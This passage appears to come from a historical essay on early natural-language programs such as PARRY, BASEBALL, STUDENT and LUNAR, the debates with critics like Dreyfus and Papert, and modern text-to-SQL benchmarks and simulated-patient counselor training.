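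Colby concluded that a model of the mind is always a plausible guess, and that further tests can only make it more plausible. He thought a model was worth having if researchers could test it and then measurably improve it as a result, and that PARRY met this standard. As evidence, he gave new ratings from psychiatrists and graduate students, who had scored how well PARRY and human patients understood language on a scale from 0 to 9. An earlier version of PARRY got 5.25, a newer one got 5.48, and the human patients got 7.42.

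The improvement was small, about a tenth of the distance between the old version and the patients, and it came in a part of the program that has little to do with the theory. In reply to a different criticism, Colby wrote that his group had not tried to suggest how people process language. They wanted a method that worked on unrestricted English typed at normal speed, and they considered programs with a full grammar too fragile for that. The better comprehension score therefore made PARRY a better imitation, but it was not evidence about whether humiliation causes paranoia.

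Joseph Weizenbaum turned the objection into a joke. In a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, he announced a model of infantile autism that responded just as he supposed an autistic patient would, which was not at all. He had validated it by Colby's method, he wrote, by asking psychiatrists for a diagnosis, and it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. (The joke depends on a crude picture of autism.)

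Weizenbaum's typewriter joke is a good argument against any test based only on whether the output looks right to a psychiatrist. It is less fair to PARRY, because ratings of the program had changed with its settings. The typewriter had no settings and would not have resembled a patient who spoke.

The more of a program's behaviour we see, the more we can infer about the mechanism that produces it. Many mechanisms can produce silence, fewer can produce a short interview about gambling, and fewer still can answer any question. In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's game as an extremely demanding test, provided that the judges may ask anything. He complained in the same essay that PARRY's judges did not ask probing questions.

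### The sentences PARRY had ready

Another criticism was that PARRY seemed paranoid only because people had written paranoid sentences for it. A psychiatrist who reads "I know what you doctors are up to" will think of paranoia no matter how the program came to print it. Colby called this "a weighty criticism", because if it were right, the theory of humiliation and all the program's rules would be unnecessary.

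He replied that a program still needs some way to choose a sentence, and pointed to how much more disordered RANDOM-PARRY had seemed.

This answers only part of the criticism, because RANDOM-PARRY could not recognize topics. A program that picks a sentence about horses when the interviewer mentions horses will sound less disordered than one that picks at random, even if it has no emotional rules. To test the theory, Colby's group would have needed a version of PARRY that recognized remarks as usual but kept Fear, Anger and Mistrust fixed. If psychiatrists had found that version just as convincing, the emotional rules would have been unnecessary. Comparing the strong and weak versions does not test the theory either, because they differed in their delusions as well as in their emotional settings.

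Colby agreed that the prepared sentences were one of PARRY's major shortcomings, and his group was trying to connect the wording of its replies more closely to the theory of paranoia. Little was known then about how a program could compose its own English in a particular person's style.

Critics also called PARRY's performance an illusion, because people who get a few sensible answers assume that there is much more behind them. Colby answered that a model of a paranoid patient has to be a paranoid, a patient and a person, and that PARRY did reasonably well as the first two but failed as a person because it knew too little. He did not think typing in "tomes of facts" would fix this, since extra facts had made some other programs perform worse.

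PARRY lacked more than knowledge. Colby's later account of the program, *Modeling a Paranoid Mind*, appeared in 1981 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries by other researchers. Sengers quotes part of a conversation with PARRY from Kochen's commentary. Asked whether he would rather be outside the hospital, the patient answers, "Yes I am. This place is not for me." Asked where he would live, he answers that he lives in San Jose. (The next question, about rent and food, is the one PARRY answered with the time.) In both answers, PARRY misses the word "would" and treats a question about an imagined future as one about the present. More facts about San Jose would not have helped.

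### Fear with a reason

In a commentary that Sengers also quotes, the philosopher Joseph Agassi pointed out that a person who feels persecuted has something wrong with him if nobody is persecuting him, but is behaving normally if somebody is. Improving PARRY's English would not have solved this problem.

If the bookie whom Smith beat up really had friends in the Mafia who were looking for Smith, PARRY's rules and replies would be the same, but Smith would be a frightened man with good reason to change the subject. So the rules alone can't make Smith paranoid. His beliefs must also be false, or he must hold them despite good evidence against them. A full theory would need to explain how a paranoid person treats evidence against his beliefs.

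The psychiatrists in Colby's tests ran into this problem with the human patient who feared the Hell's Angels. One wondered aloud whether the story was true, exaggerated or a delusion. Another commented that the patient might be telling the truth after he said he had known some of the gang's drug dealers. They could only go by what he typed, but they still rated him as paranoid.

Colby's tests also could not check the theory's starting point. They recorded what patients typed and how paranoid, angry or confused it seemed to psychiatrists, which doesn't show whether the man who feared the Hell's Angels judged himself inadequate.

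Sengers concludes from the ratings that PARRY resembled psychiatrists' idea of a paranoid patient more than it resembled real patients. The figures fit her interpretation, since PARRY seemed more mistrustful and suspicious than the patients and less deluded. A psychiatrist designed the program and other psychiatrists judged it, so if most of the profession shared a mistaken picture of paranoia, a program built from that picture would do well in the test.

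A related criticism was that Colby's group should have collected more data on naturally occurring paranoia before building a model. Colby replied that nobody knows when it is time to begin theorizing, and that anyone who rejected PARRY had to accept a rival theory or wait without one. He thought waiting for perfection could paralyse a field whose patients needed help. His argument is a good reason to build a rough model early, but it does not support PARRY in particular.

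Colby's strongest claim, that PARRY was a workable possible explanation of paranoia, therefore holds up reasonably well. The program showed that a few rules about threat and mistrust can produce talk that psychiatrists recognize as paranoid, but it gave almost no evidence that patients follow those rules.

### Treating patients and training students

Some critics thought the model would be useless even if it was right. Colby replied that its usefulness in treatment depended on what caused paranoia. If the cause was damage to the brain, which he compared to a computer's hardware, a theory about symbols would help little. If the cause was learned strategies, which he compared to a program, therapists could try to change them. They might desensitise the patient to humiliation, or talk through his feelings about it until he rejected his low opinion of himself.

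Colby admitted that PARRY could not show how anyone becomes paranoid, but he pointed out that doctors often treat illnesses whose causes they do not know, such as diabetes with insulin and mania with lithium. Doctors had good reason to use those drugs, though, because patients who took them got better, and Colby had no such results for his proposals. Sengers notes that Colby was less hopeful in his book, where he wrote that treatments based on language did not seem very effective in psychosis. According to 99% Invisible, he later developed an interactive program called "Overcoming Depression".

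Colby also proposed using PARRY to train medical students. They could interview it for hours before they met a patient, and learn which remarks made it withhold information or break off the conversation. Their mistakes would harm nobody. By the standard in *Validation*, this use required only evidence that students learned from it, but he gave none in his 1974 reply to critics.

Whether PARRY explains paranoia still matters to some extent when the program is used for training. A student who practised on PARRY might conclude that a doctor who offends a paranoid patient can never fully regain the patient's trust. This may be true of patients, but the student would have learned it from the minimum that Colby's group had set for Mistrust. A teacher who used the program would need to know which of its behaviours were based on clinical experience and which were guesses.

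Language models now make it easy to simulate a patient who can talk about rent, food and San Jose, and researchers have begun to measure what trainees learn from practising with one. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Ryan Louie and colleagues randomly assigned 94 novice counselors to practise with a simulated patient, with or without AI feedback on their messages. Those who received feedback improved in their use of questions and reflections (restating what the client seems to feel). Those who practised without feedback did not improve, and their use of empathy got worse.

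Louie and colleagues measured changes in the counselors, whereas Colby's judges had rated only the patient. The result also bears on Colby's proposal, since a student alone with PARRY for hours would have been in much the same position as the group that did not improve. A realistic patient may not be enough if nobody tells the student what went wrong. The study could not show how much the simulated patient contributed, because both groups had one.

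## Why did the programs stay inside small subjects?

PARRY had no sensible answer to a question about rent, and the other programs were just as narrow. Most of the researchers who built them expected the methods to work on other subjects, and several described what they thought would get in the way.

### From baseball to voting records

Green and colleagues expected BASEBALL's grammar and search to work unchanged on a new subject, such as voting records. But some subroutines in the dictionary applied only to baseball, so a new subject would probably need its own. It would probably also need routines to calculate values missing from the file, as BASEBALL had to calculate the home team.

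Suppose BASEBALL had to answer questions about a file listing each candidate's votes in each state at each presidential election. "Vote" can be a noun or a verb, like "score", so the rule for "score" would work for it too. The routine for "beat" might need almost no change, since the winner has more votes just as a winning team has more runs. The routine that decided whether "Boston" meant a city or a team would be useless. "Did Kennedy carry Illinois?" would need a new routine that compared Kennedy's votes in the state with every other candidate's. "Did the incumbent win?" would need one that looked up the winner of the previous election, and it would still give the wrong answer for 1964, because Lyndon Johnson was president but had not been elected president in 1960. None of these routines is hard to write, but somebody who knows about elections has to think of each one.

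Green and colleagues hoped that extending BASEBALL would mean changing only a small part of the program, but Bobrow judged that it would take extensive reprogramming. Both could be right, because the main routines might stay the same while the special ones needed a great deal of work.

### What any child knows

Simmons's group at the System Development Corporation could not narrow the subject in the same way, because its program, SYNTHEX, looked for answers in an encyclopaedia. In a 1966 paper, excerpted on HOPL, Simmons reviewed five years of this work and listed what had failed. A dictionary of synonyms helped little, and even a well-coded thesaurus did not solve the problem. The group also saved the grammatical contexts in which each word occurred, which looked promising but did not capture the meaning either.

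Simmons concluded that a program needed "a knowledge of the world" as well as definitions. His examples were that cows eat grass, that walls are vertical and that grass doesn't eat. Synonyms can connect "eat" with "consume", but they don't rule out a reading in which the grass eats the cow.

He and John Burger therefore designed what they called a conceptual dictionary, which was to store four kinds of information about a word.

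| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Classes it belongs to | An aardvark is an animal |
| Attributes | An aardvark is scaly |
| Things it has | John has a wallet; John has a nose |
| Actions it does or undergoes | Aardvarks eat ants; natives eat aardvarks |

(Real aardvarks have hair. A program that gets its knowledge from typed sentences will store whatever people type.)

Burger answered questions about the program at a conference in California in August 1965. Gerard Salton, a leading researcher in document retrieval, objected that such a system was inherently impossible to extend. He said it would work nicely with various kinds of fish but run into trouble with whales, because it would not know how to deal with aquatic mammals. He compared it to BASEBALL, which he said would have trouble if a new team appeared. A participant named Young replied that the two programs were quite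 different, and that the dictionary was very general and could in principle grow without limit.

BASEBALL would have been harder to extend to new kinds of facts than to new teams. The American League added two teams in 1961, the year the paper on the program appeared. To include them, the builders would have had to add results to the file, names to the dictionary and home cities to the routine that worked out the home team. To let people ask about pitchers, they would have had to add an attribute for pitchers and write routines for words such as "pitched" and "relieved".

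Extending a program means finding every assumption that the new case breaks, which is much harder than adding an entry. Somebody could easily type that a whale is a mammal and that whales swim. But if a routine elsewhere in the program answered questions about sea animals by listing the fish, it would leave out the whales, and perhaps nobody would notice until a user asked about them.

Burger planned to work on more complicated relationships later. He said the immediate extensions would be "more trivial" and would add a great deal of the knowledge that any child has. A child knows an enormous number of these trivial facts, and the program had almost no room for them.

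### Three hundred words instead of fifty thousand

STUDENT filled the memory of its IBM 7094, and Simmons's dictionary program was even shorter of memory. Its 47K held 200 to 300 English words, but he wanted 20,000 to 50,000 for even an early working system.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much memory he needed, in machine words (called cells here to avoid confusion with English words):

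```
47,000 cells ÷ 250 entries       =  about 190 cells per entry
190 cells × 20,000 entries       =  3.8 million cells
190 cells × 50,000 entries       =  9.5 million cells
```

Each entry actually used less memory than this estimate suggests, because the 47K also had to hold the program. Simmons expected a future version of LISP to use up to four million cells on disk. By the same estimate, that would have been just enough for his smaller vocabulary and less than half of what the larger one needed.

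Disks were slower than main memory and poorly suited to list processing. Dictionary entries consisted largely of links to other entries, so if the program fetched one section of the dictionary from disk, the links leading out of that section were broken. Burger said that his group had not yet found a good solution. LISP also treated each English word as an indivisible unit. The program could not detect that "dogs" is "dog" with an "s" added, so somebody had to enter that connection as a separate fact.

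More memory would not have solved the problem of searching, which also held back the logic programs. Bobrow (1966) explained in *Problems in Natural Language Communication with Computers* that good indexes reduce the search when the subject is limited, but he knew of no really good solution for a general store of facts. Several programs could draw conclusions, he wrote, but none could yet do so with a large, general collection of data.

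Ambiguity also grows with the vocabulary. Bobrow's example was "Parker is in the pen", where "pen" may mean a fountain pen, a pig pen or, if Parker is a convict, a prison. Like BASEBALL's builders, he suggested letting the program ask the user. This is reasonable when such questions are rare, but a program with 50,000 words would find several meanings in a large share of ordinary sentences.

In 1970 Schwarcz and colleagues made a similar assessment of Protosynthex III, the program that had worked out who lost the battle of Waterloo. They thought they could develop it into a practical system for large databases, but only by changing how it stored facts and how it searched them.

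### Simmons's two surveys

The abstract of Simmons's 1965 survey, reprinted in HOPL's *DEACON* entry, divides fifteen working programs into four classes. The first searched data stored as lists, as BASEBALL did. The second used diagrams or pictures, the third searched ordinary text, and the fourth drew logical inferences. He thought the hardest questions for a general-purpose program were how to measure meaning, deal with ambiguity, translate English into formal languages and search large tree structures.

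One of the fifteen, DEACON, was an early attempt at a more general design. Frederick Thompson and James Craig built it at General Electric so that the operators of a communication system could eventually question a computer in a subset of English. Most programs worked out a sentence's grammar before relating it to the data. DEACON did both at once, because its grammatical classes of words matched the categories of the data. Parsing a sentence therefore produced the names of lists and the operations to carry out on them. Given "ships in Boston", for example, a program of this kind would find whatever appeared on both the list of ships and the list of things in Boston. Simmons thought the method would suit a broad range of data.

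In 1966, Simmons wrote as if a larger dictionary mainly required a version of LISP that could use a disk. In his second survey, in 1970, he was more cautious about scale. He considered the existing methods effective beginnings, but doubted that they would work for subtle aspects of meaning or for large parts of English. All the experiments had been small. Dictionaries with thousands of entries would need grammars and rules of meaning to match, and he thought the added complexity might require entirely different approaches.

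### How LUNAR turned questions into procedures

William Woods recalled in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (1978) that many programs of the mid-1960s relied on particular assumptions about how the data was arranged, even when interpreting the question. He set out to remove this cause of narrowness with one program that could work with many databases. For his 1967 Harvard thesis, he designed a method around airline timetables. He later programmed it but did not connect it to real timetable data.

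Woods tested whether the method was general by applying it to data that nobody had arranged with questions in mind. He chose the grammar that his own program used for parsing, which was stored as a network of states joined by arcs, and the program could then handle questions such as "How many arcs leave state NP/?" BASEBALL's builders had not made this kind of check. Woods's test was still a weak one, since he picked the new subject and wrote the rules for it himself.

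In 1970 NASA asked Woods to help geologists use its table of chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. According to Johnson (1985), in *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, finding the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without such help meant writing a program and knowing that aluminium was listed as AL203 and the rocks as "Type A's". Woods and his colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the first version of LUNAR in six months. It had a dictionary of about 3,500 words, more than ten times the size of Simmons's, and the table had 13,000 entries.

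LUNAR first parsed the question, then applied rules that turned the result into a small program. One rule covered sentences like "S10046 contains silicon", where S10046 is the number of a rock sample. The subject had to be a sample, the verb had to be "have" or "contain", and the object had to be a chemical element, an oxide or an isotope. If all of this was true, the rule produced an instruction that looked roughly like this:

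```
(CONTAIN S10046 SILICON)
```

CONTAIN was a LISP routine that looked in the table and returned true or false. In LUNAR, then, the meaning of the sentence was a procedure for finding out whether it was true. Woods called this approach procedural semantics.

Requests about many samples used a general routine called FOR. Here is Woods's example of a request for every sample that contains silicon:

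```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) :
     (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ;
     (PRINTOUT X1))
```

The part after the slash makes the computer go through the samples one at a time, calling each one X1. The part after the colon is a test, and the part after the semicolon is what to do with each sample that passes. Changing EVERY to a number would make the computer stop once it had found that many.

The same notation could express differences that depend on the order of "every" and "some". Woods compared "Every sample contains some element" with "There is some element that every sample contains". With the details simplified, these become:

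```
(FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ;
     (FOR SOME Y / ELEMENT ; (CONTAIN X Y)))

(FOR SOME Y / ELEMENT ;
     (FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ; (CONTAIN X Y)))
```

If one sample contained only silicon and another contained only titanium, the first statement would be true and the second false.

LUNAR built its procedures out of small parts, which users could combine in ways nobody had planned. It could count anything it could list, so "How many minerals are there?" needed no special work. The logical words and the routines for counting and averaging had nothing to do with the moon, so Woods could have used them for any subject. But CONTAIN, the technical vocabulary and the rule for the verb "contain" were specific to geology, and somebody would have had to write their equivalents for each new database. Woods had separated the part that had to change from the part that did not, as Green and colleagues had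 hoped to do.

LUNAR also left out much of its own subject on purpose. The final report, quoted in Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, gives "Does the moon have a hot core?" as an example of a question the program was not meant to answer, since interpreting the data was the scientist's job.

### What the geologists asked

In January 1971 Woods's group demonstrated LUNAR at a conference on lunar science for an hour or two a day over about three days. Geologists made 111 requests in their own words. Woods reported the results as percentages, which give approximate counts.

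| Result | Share | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and answered correctly | 78% | 87 |
| Failed because of a clerical slip, such as a mistake in the dictionary | 12% | 13 |
| Failed because of a serious problem in parsing or interpretation | 10% | 11 |

The 90 percent success rate that writers often give for LUNAR counts clerical slips as successes because Woods's group could easily correct them. The geologists did not get the right answer the first time to questions that failed because of these slips, so 78 percent is a better measure of their experience.

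LUNAR's test with geologists was much fairer than any given to BASEBALL. BASEBALL's builders wrote its published questions themselves, and they knew which wordings would work. The geologists had not seen LUNAR's rules, and they asked about rocks they were studying. Woods's group also counted the failures, so a poor result would have shown.

Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, pointed out some ways the test was still easier than real use. A typist entered the questions, which removed spelling mistakes and odd abbreviations. Somebody also screened out questions that compared things, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions about facts that were not in the database. The test therefore measured how well LUNAR coped with the wording of suitable questions, but gave little evidence of how many of the geologists' questions were suitable. Woods wrote that LUNAR never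 had a full test in operational use.

People who weren't geologists had more difficulty. Johnson describes a psychology student who tried five questions before finding one that LUNAR could understand. He asked, "What is the average weight of all your samples?" LUNAR's grammar did not cover "all your", its data did not include weights, and it had no concept of owning the samples. The geologists did better partly because they knew what such data was likely to contain.

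Even so, few other programs had a comparable test. Tennant quotes Stanley Petrick, who wrote in 1976 that LUNAR was the only question-answering system that anyone had tried to evaluate for how well it met its intended users' needs. Tennant also looked through the papers on language at the main artificial intelligence conference of 1979. Leaving out two of his own, he found that 35 of 38 did not mention evaluation. Papers usually described the program and printed about twenty sentences it had handled correctly.

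He used PLANES, a program that answered questions about aircraft, to show how misleading such examples can be. PLANES correctly interpreted "How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970", but not "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May". Its designers had defined "perform" as carrying out maintenance, because that was what the word usually meant in their data. BASEBALL's dictionary had relied on the same kind of shortcut, but in PLANES the shortcut failed even without a change of subject.

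### Asking a database in English today

Turning English questions into database queries is still an active field, now called text-to-SQL. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), most early systems used templates or hand-written grammars that worked in narrow subjects and struggled with unfamiliar databases. A language model receives the question and the names of the tables and columns, then writes the query. It has usually learned from its training text what it means to carry a state or pitch a game, so nobody needs to write a dictionary for each new subject.

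Researchers test the models on databases that were not used to train them. One well-known benchmark, Spider, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases from 138 different fields. The usual measure is execution accuracy, which *BADGER* (2026) defines as whether the model's query returns the same result as a correct query. A wrong query can pass this test by luck. If the Red Sox played all their July games in Boston, a query that left out the day would still return the right place for July 7.

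Models score much lower on databases like those that companies use. *GROUND* (2026) reports a large drop between Spider and its successor, Spider 2.0, which uses complex business systems. It also cites a benchmark built from private data warehouses, where models that excelled in public tests did poorly. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answers 50.6 percent of a simplified version of Spider 2.0, according to *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a table published by the vendor Interfaze. Interfaze ranks its own product first, with 52.9 percent, so the table is weak evidence about which system is best, but it suggests that even the simplified version is difficult.

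*EntSQL* (2026) gives the lowest scores. Its questions depend on company rules and definitions, which the systems have to find in long documents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did best, with an average accuracy of 15.9 percent over 1,066 questions in English. Without the documents, no system got more than 0.8 percent of the hardest questions right. Much of the difficulty was in finding and applying the right rule, since the systems did better when they were given the relevant passages. BASEBALL's builders could define "beat" once, but a company may define "active customer" in the middle of a long policy document, and a system can't work out the definition from the name of a column.

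Some of the errors are in the tests. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of text-to-SQL agents, cites a paper on "pervasive annotation errors" in the benchmarks, which are mistakes in the material researchers use to score the models. Small tests can also mislead. In *ESQ-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 95.8 percent on the third of three groups of questions in an early version of the test. It scored 57.2 percent on that group after the researchers expanded the whole test from 142 questions to 550.

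Users have the most trouble with queries that run normally but return a believable wrong answer. Anyone who knew baseball could spot a misread question in BASEBALL's printed specification list. A query that joins a dozen company tables is much harder to check, especially for someone who asked in English because they don't know SQL.

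## Did the programs support the claims made for machine intelligence?

Herbert Simon made some of the boldest claims before any of the six programs existed. In a 1957 talk he announced that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and that in the foreseeable future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Eight years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted these predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and found little progress toward them.

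None of Simon's four predictions came true by 1967. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, and AI systems now discover and prove important theorems, so at least two of the predictions came true decades late. His list did not mention reading English, but in 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which would include translating a novel or interviewing a patient.

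The summary of Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described the field as "in its starting transient", an engineering term for the unsettled moments just after a circuit is switched on. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Darrach (1970), in *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, contrasted the 1967 forecast with Minsky's 1982 remark to a reporter that the AI problem was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken.

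### Minsky on STUDENT

Minsky, who had supervised the work on STUDENT, used the program as evidence of machine intelligence. In *Scientific American* in 1966 he wrote that "it understands English". In *Semantic Information Processing*, the 1968 book in which he collected STUDENT and four other programs, he called STUDENT "a demonstration par excellence of the power of using meaning to solve linguistic problems".

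STUDENT gave some support to these claims. Minsky pointed out that it settled some ambiguities by checking whether the resulting equations could be solved. In the rectangle problem, for example, it replaced "perimeter" with a definition only after the equations had failed without one. The program's reading of a phrase therefore depended on a fact about the subject matter, that the problem must have a solution.

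But this was nearly all the meaning STUDENT used. Ross Quillian, whose own program is in the same book, wrote that programs like Bobrow's set up their equations by an almost entirely "syntactic" procedure, and that anyone who tried to extend the range of English they could handle would have to add more and more facts about meaning. In a 2011 interview, *Developing programs that could understand written questions*, Minsky similarly said that STUDENT did remarkably well considering that "it didn't know what most of the words meant". He also compared it to a typical, not very good high school student, but Bobrow's thesis has no test scores that would support the comparison.

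### A first step toward what?

The programmers claimed less for their programs than others did. Bobrow called STUDENT "a first step toward natural language communication with computers", and near the end of his thesis he wrote that researchers were far from a program that could understand even a very large segment of English. Green and colleagues presented BASEBALL as a first version with many restrictions. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who reprinted the BASEBALL paper in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, made a larger claim there, calling the program an "important initial step" toward discovering the information processing behind comprehension.

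In a 1965 footnote, Dreyfus mocked Feigenbaum and Feldman's definition of progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. In his later book he quoted a similar warning from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who had worked on machine translation. Bar-Hillel had noticed that people who got a computer to do something for the first time tended to treat the rest as a technical exercise. He thought getting a computer to do something a little was a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well.

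The argument is sound as a warning, but whether BASEBALL was a first step depends on the goal. It was a first step toward asking a database questions in English, since LUNAR and today's text-to-SQL systems do the same job with far more data. Feigenbaum and Feldman had a different goal, and they had little reason to think the program was a step toward it, because it found answers by comparing attribute-value pairs and nobody had shown that people comprehend sentences that way.

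Dreyfus argued that the whole field had a history of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. In 1960 the developer of a geometry program had expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and they were not. A reviewer had praised the same program for finding a proof that, the reviewer said, the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem, which is taught in schools, was that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, and Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300.

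### Dreyfus's reading of STUDENT

Dreyfus first discussed STUDENT at length in 1972, in *What Computers Can't Do*, the first edition of the 1992 book. He chose it because Minsky had presented it as the most successful program in his collection, and he examined it using questions Minsky had suggested for judging such work.

Dreyfus began with the choice of problem. Bobrow had explained that a restricted subject simplifies many things, and that algebra was convenient because equations were a ready-made way to store the information. Dreyfus thought this already explained most of the program's success. STUDENT's way of turning sentences into equations works because algebra problems are written to have solutions. A program reading a letter could not use solvability to tell a good reading from a bad one, because letters aren't written to be solved.

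The restriction also removed most of the ambiguity, which Dreyfus considered the main reason English is hard for machines. He gave the example of STUDENT misreading "times" in Bobrow's phrase about going to the movies.

Bobrow defined the word "understands" in his own way, and his definition was easy to meet. Dreyfus agreed that Bobrow had been careful and open about this. But he thought that anyone who reads "understands" where "processes" would do will feel that the program has something to do with human understanding. Dreyfus accused Minsky of exploiting the ambiguity by dropping Bobrow's quotation marks.

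Minsky also wrote that STUDENT had an enormous "learning potential". He argued that once it was told that distance equals speed times time, it could handle a large new part of high school algebra. Dreyfus answered that the program had only been given another equation, and could not even use it twice in one problem.

Finally, Hubert Dreyfus criticized Bobrow's belief that the method would extend. He thought Bobrow's first step was another case of the mistake Bar-Hillel had described, and he wrote that no more sophisticated theory had followed in five years. He concluded that STUDENT was a trick that "says nothing either for or against the possibility of machine understanding".

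### What the thesis says about his charges

Most of Dreyfus's description is accurate. Bobrow did choose algebra because it was easier, and the faults Dreyfus listed are in Bobrow's own chapter on the program's limits. The complaint about quotation marks is slightly off, because Bobrow himself wrote, without any, that STUDENT understands English "in this sense". He could do so because he had just explained what he meant. Minsky's sentence lacked that explanation, so a magazine reader would take the words in their ordinary meaning.

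Dreyfus was right that STUDENT could use an equation only once per problem, but the sentence he quoted as Bobrow's admission is about something else. In it Bobrow tells users to keep to one phrase for each quantity. He discusses the equations a page later, with a remedy that Dreyfus left out. Instead of adding the general equation directly, the program would look for every set of quantities in the problem that fitted it, and add a copy for each:

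```
General    distance           = speed           × time
Copy 1     distance of train  = speed of train  × time of train
Copy 2     distance of plane  = speed of plane  × time of plane
```

Bobrow had not built this, and a program that matched phrases by their words might have paired the train's speed with the plane's time. But he had given a reason to think the fault could be fixed. The fault weakens Minsky's claim more than Bobrow's, since many textbook problems about distance involve two travellers.

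Dreyfus also wrote that Minsky and Bobrow dismissed all their difficulties as limits of the technology, such as small memories. This is unfair to Bobrow, who complained that STUDENT filled the computer but also wrote that fixing some failures would require a much more sophisticated grammar and parser.

The disagreement about extension is harder to settle. Bobrow suggested adding the relations from Raphael's SIR to STUDENT, but he saw that this would bring back the ambiguity he had avoided by sticking to algebra. "Tom has 3 fish" could then be an equation about a number or a statement about what Tom owns. He proposed that the program look for one interpretation that fit all the other statements, and keep both if it found none. The number of readings would then grow quickly. A text with ten such sentences, none settled by context, would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible readings.

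Dreyfus had good reason to doubt Bobrow's plan, but he was wrong that nothing had followed. By 1968 Charniak had applied the same general plan to calculus, an extension Bobrow had forecast. But calculus problems are also puzzles with solutions, and Charniak's attempt showed how much ordinary knowledge even those require.

Minsky also recognized the difficulty. He estimated that great intelligence would need a million facts, and admitted that each program in his book would "bog down inexorably as the information files grow". Quillian's program held definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Dreyfus asked whether its stored data would grow in proportion to the number of words added or much faster, but nobody could answer.

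### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus's early papers in an angry draft of January 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert (1968) called Dreyfus irresponsible and defended Simon's honesty. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the technical problems that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had reported in their own programs as obstacles for all possible programs.

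Papert was most convincing on chess. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and by the time Papert replied, a program had beaten Dreyfus himself. Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Programs might have failed in the 1950s only because the machines were too small, but Dreyfus drew conclusions from those failures about every possible digital computer.

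Dreyfus worried about the time a computer needs to find an item in a very long list. Papert also complained that Dreyfus could imagine no method except reading the items one by one. If the list is in order, the computer can look at the middle item, discard the half that can't contain the one it wants, and repeat. For a million items this takes about 20 looks, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

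Looking things up quickly does not answer an argument that Dreyfus had taken from Bar-Hillel. A child called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He thought that giving a computer an encyclopaedia would not be enough, because the number of facts people know was in a sense infinite. Papert found such talk of infinity intolerably vague, and he had a point. But even with a finite encyclopaedia, a program would first have to determine that the sizes of things matter in this sentence, which a fast index doesn't do.

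Papert denied that the field had stagnated. He compared it to aviation, where pioneers built and flew whole aircraft and later engineers worked on specialised problems, which an amateur would mistake for a standstill. He also asked how Dreyfus measured progress, and Dreyfus had no measure. After 1965, Woods's group built LUNAR and Cordell Green's theorem prover handled nearly all of SIR's questions, so "stagnation" was the wrong word. Dreyfus was more justified in saying that the researchers' own forecasts had failed.

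Papert himself came to put more weight on knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, written in the 1970s, he and Ira Goldstein argued that intelligence depends on using large amounts of diverse knowledge rather than on a few general principles. That was close to Bar-Hillel's diagnosis. Dreyfus went further and denied that facts and rules could capture everyday understanding, because he thought much of it was skill, like riding a bicycle.

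### Two official reports

Government advisers also judged the field, but they looked at other work. In the United States, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reported in 1966 on machine translation, mainly from Russian into English. According to Dreyfus, five government agencies had by then spent about 16 million dollars on translation research in ten years. The committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no immediate prospect of useful results. American funding for machine translation fell steeply and stayed low for more than a decade.

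The ALPAC committee did not evaluate the question-answering programs BASEBALL, SIR or STUDENT, although people often cite its report as a judgement on all early work with language. It also recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting quick results in translation. Its findings bear indirectly on the programs, because translation was the first large attempt to process English without a restricted domain, and it ran into the difficulty that the small programs had been designed to avoid.

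In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of artificial intelligence. His report, published in 1973, divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a middle area of robots and general-purpose programs that was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill thought work in the first two areas was worthwhile but saw little value in the third. He wrote that discoveries in no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger, which had also held back the logic programs that followed SIR.

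Lighthill referred to ALPAC's findings on translation and discussed SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that carried out typed English commands in a simulated world of toy blocks. He did not assess any of the six programs in this history. The council cut its support, and research in the field survived at only a few British universities. Several AI researchers published replies. The fairest objection to the report was that Lighthill's division of the subject made its central area look like a leftover.

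### Weizenbaum's warning

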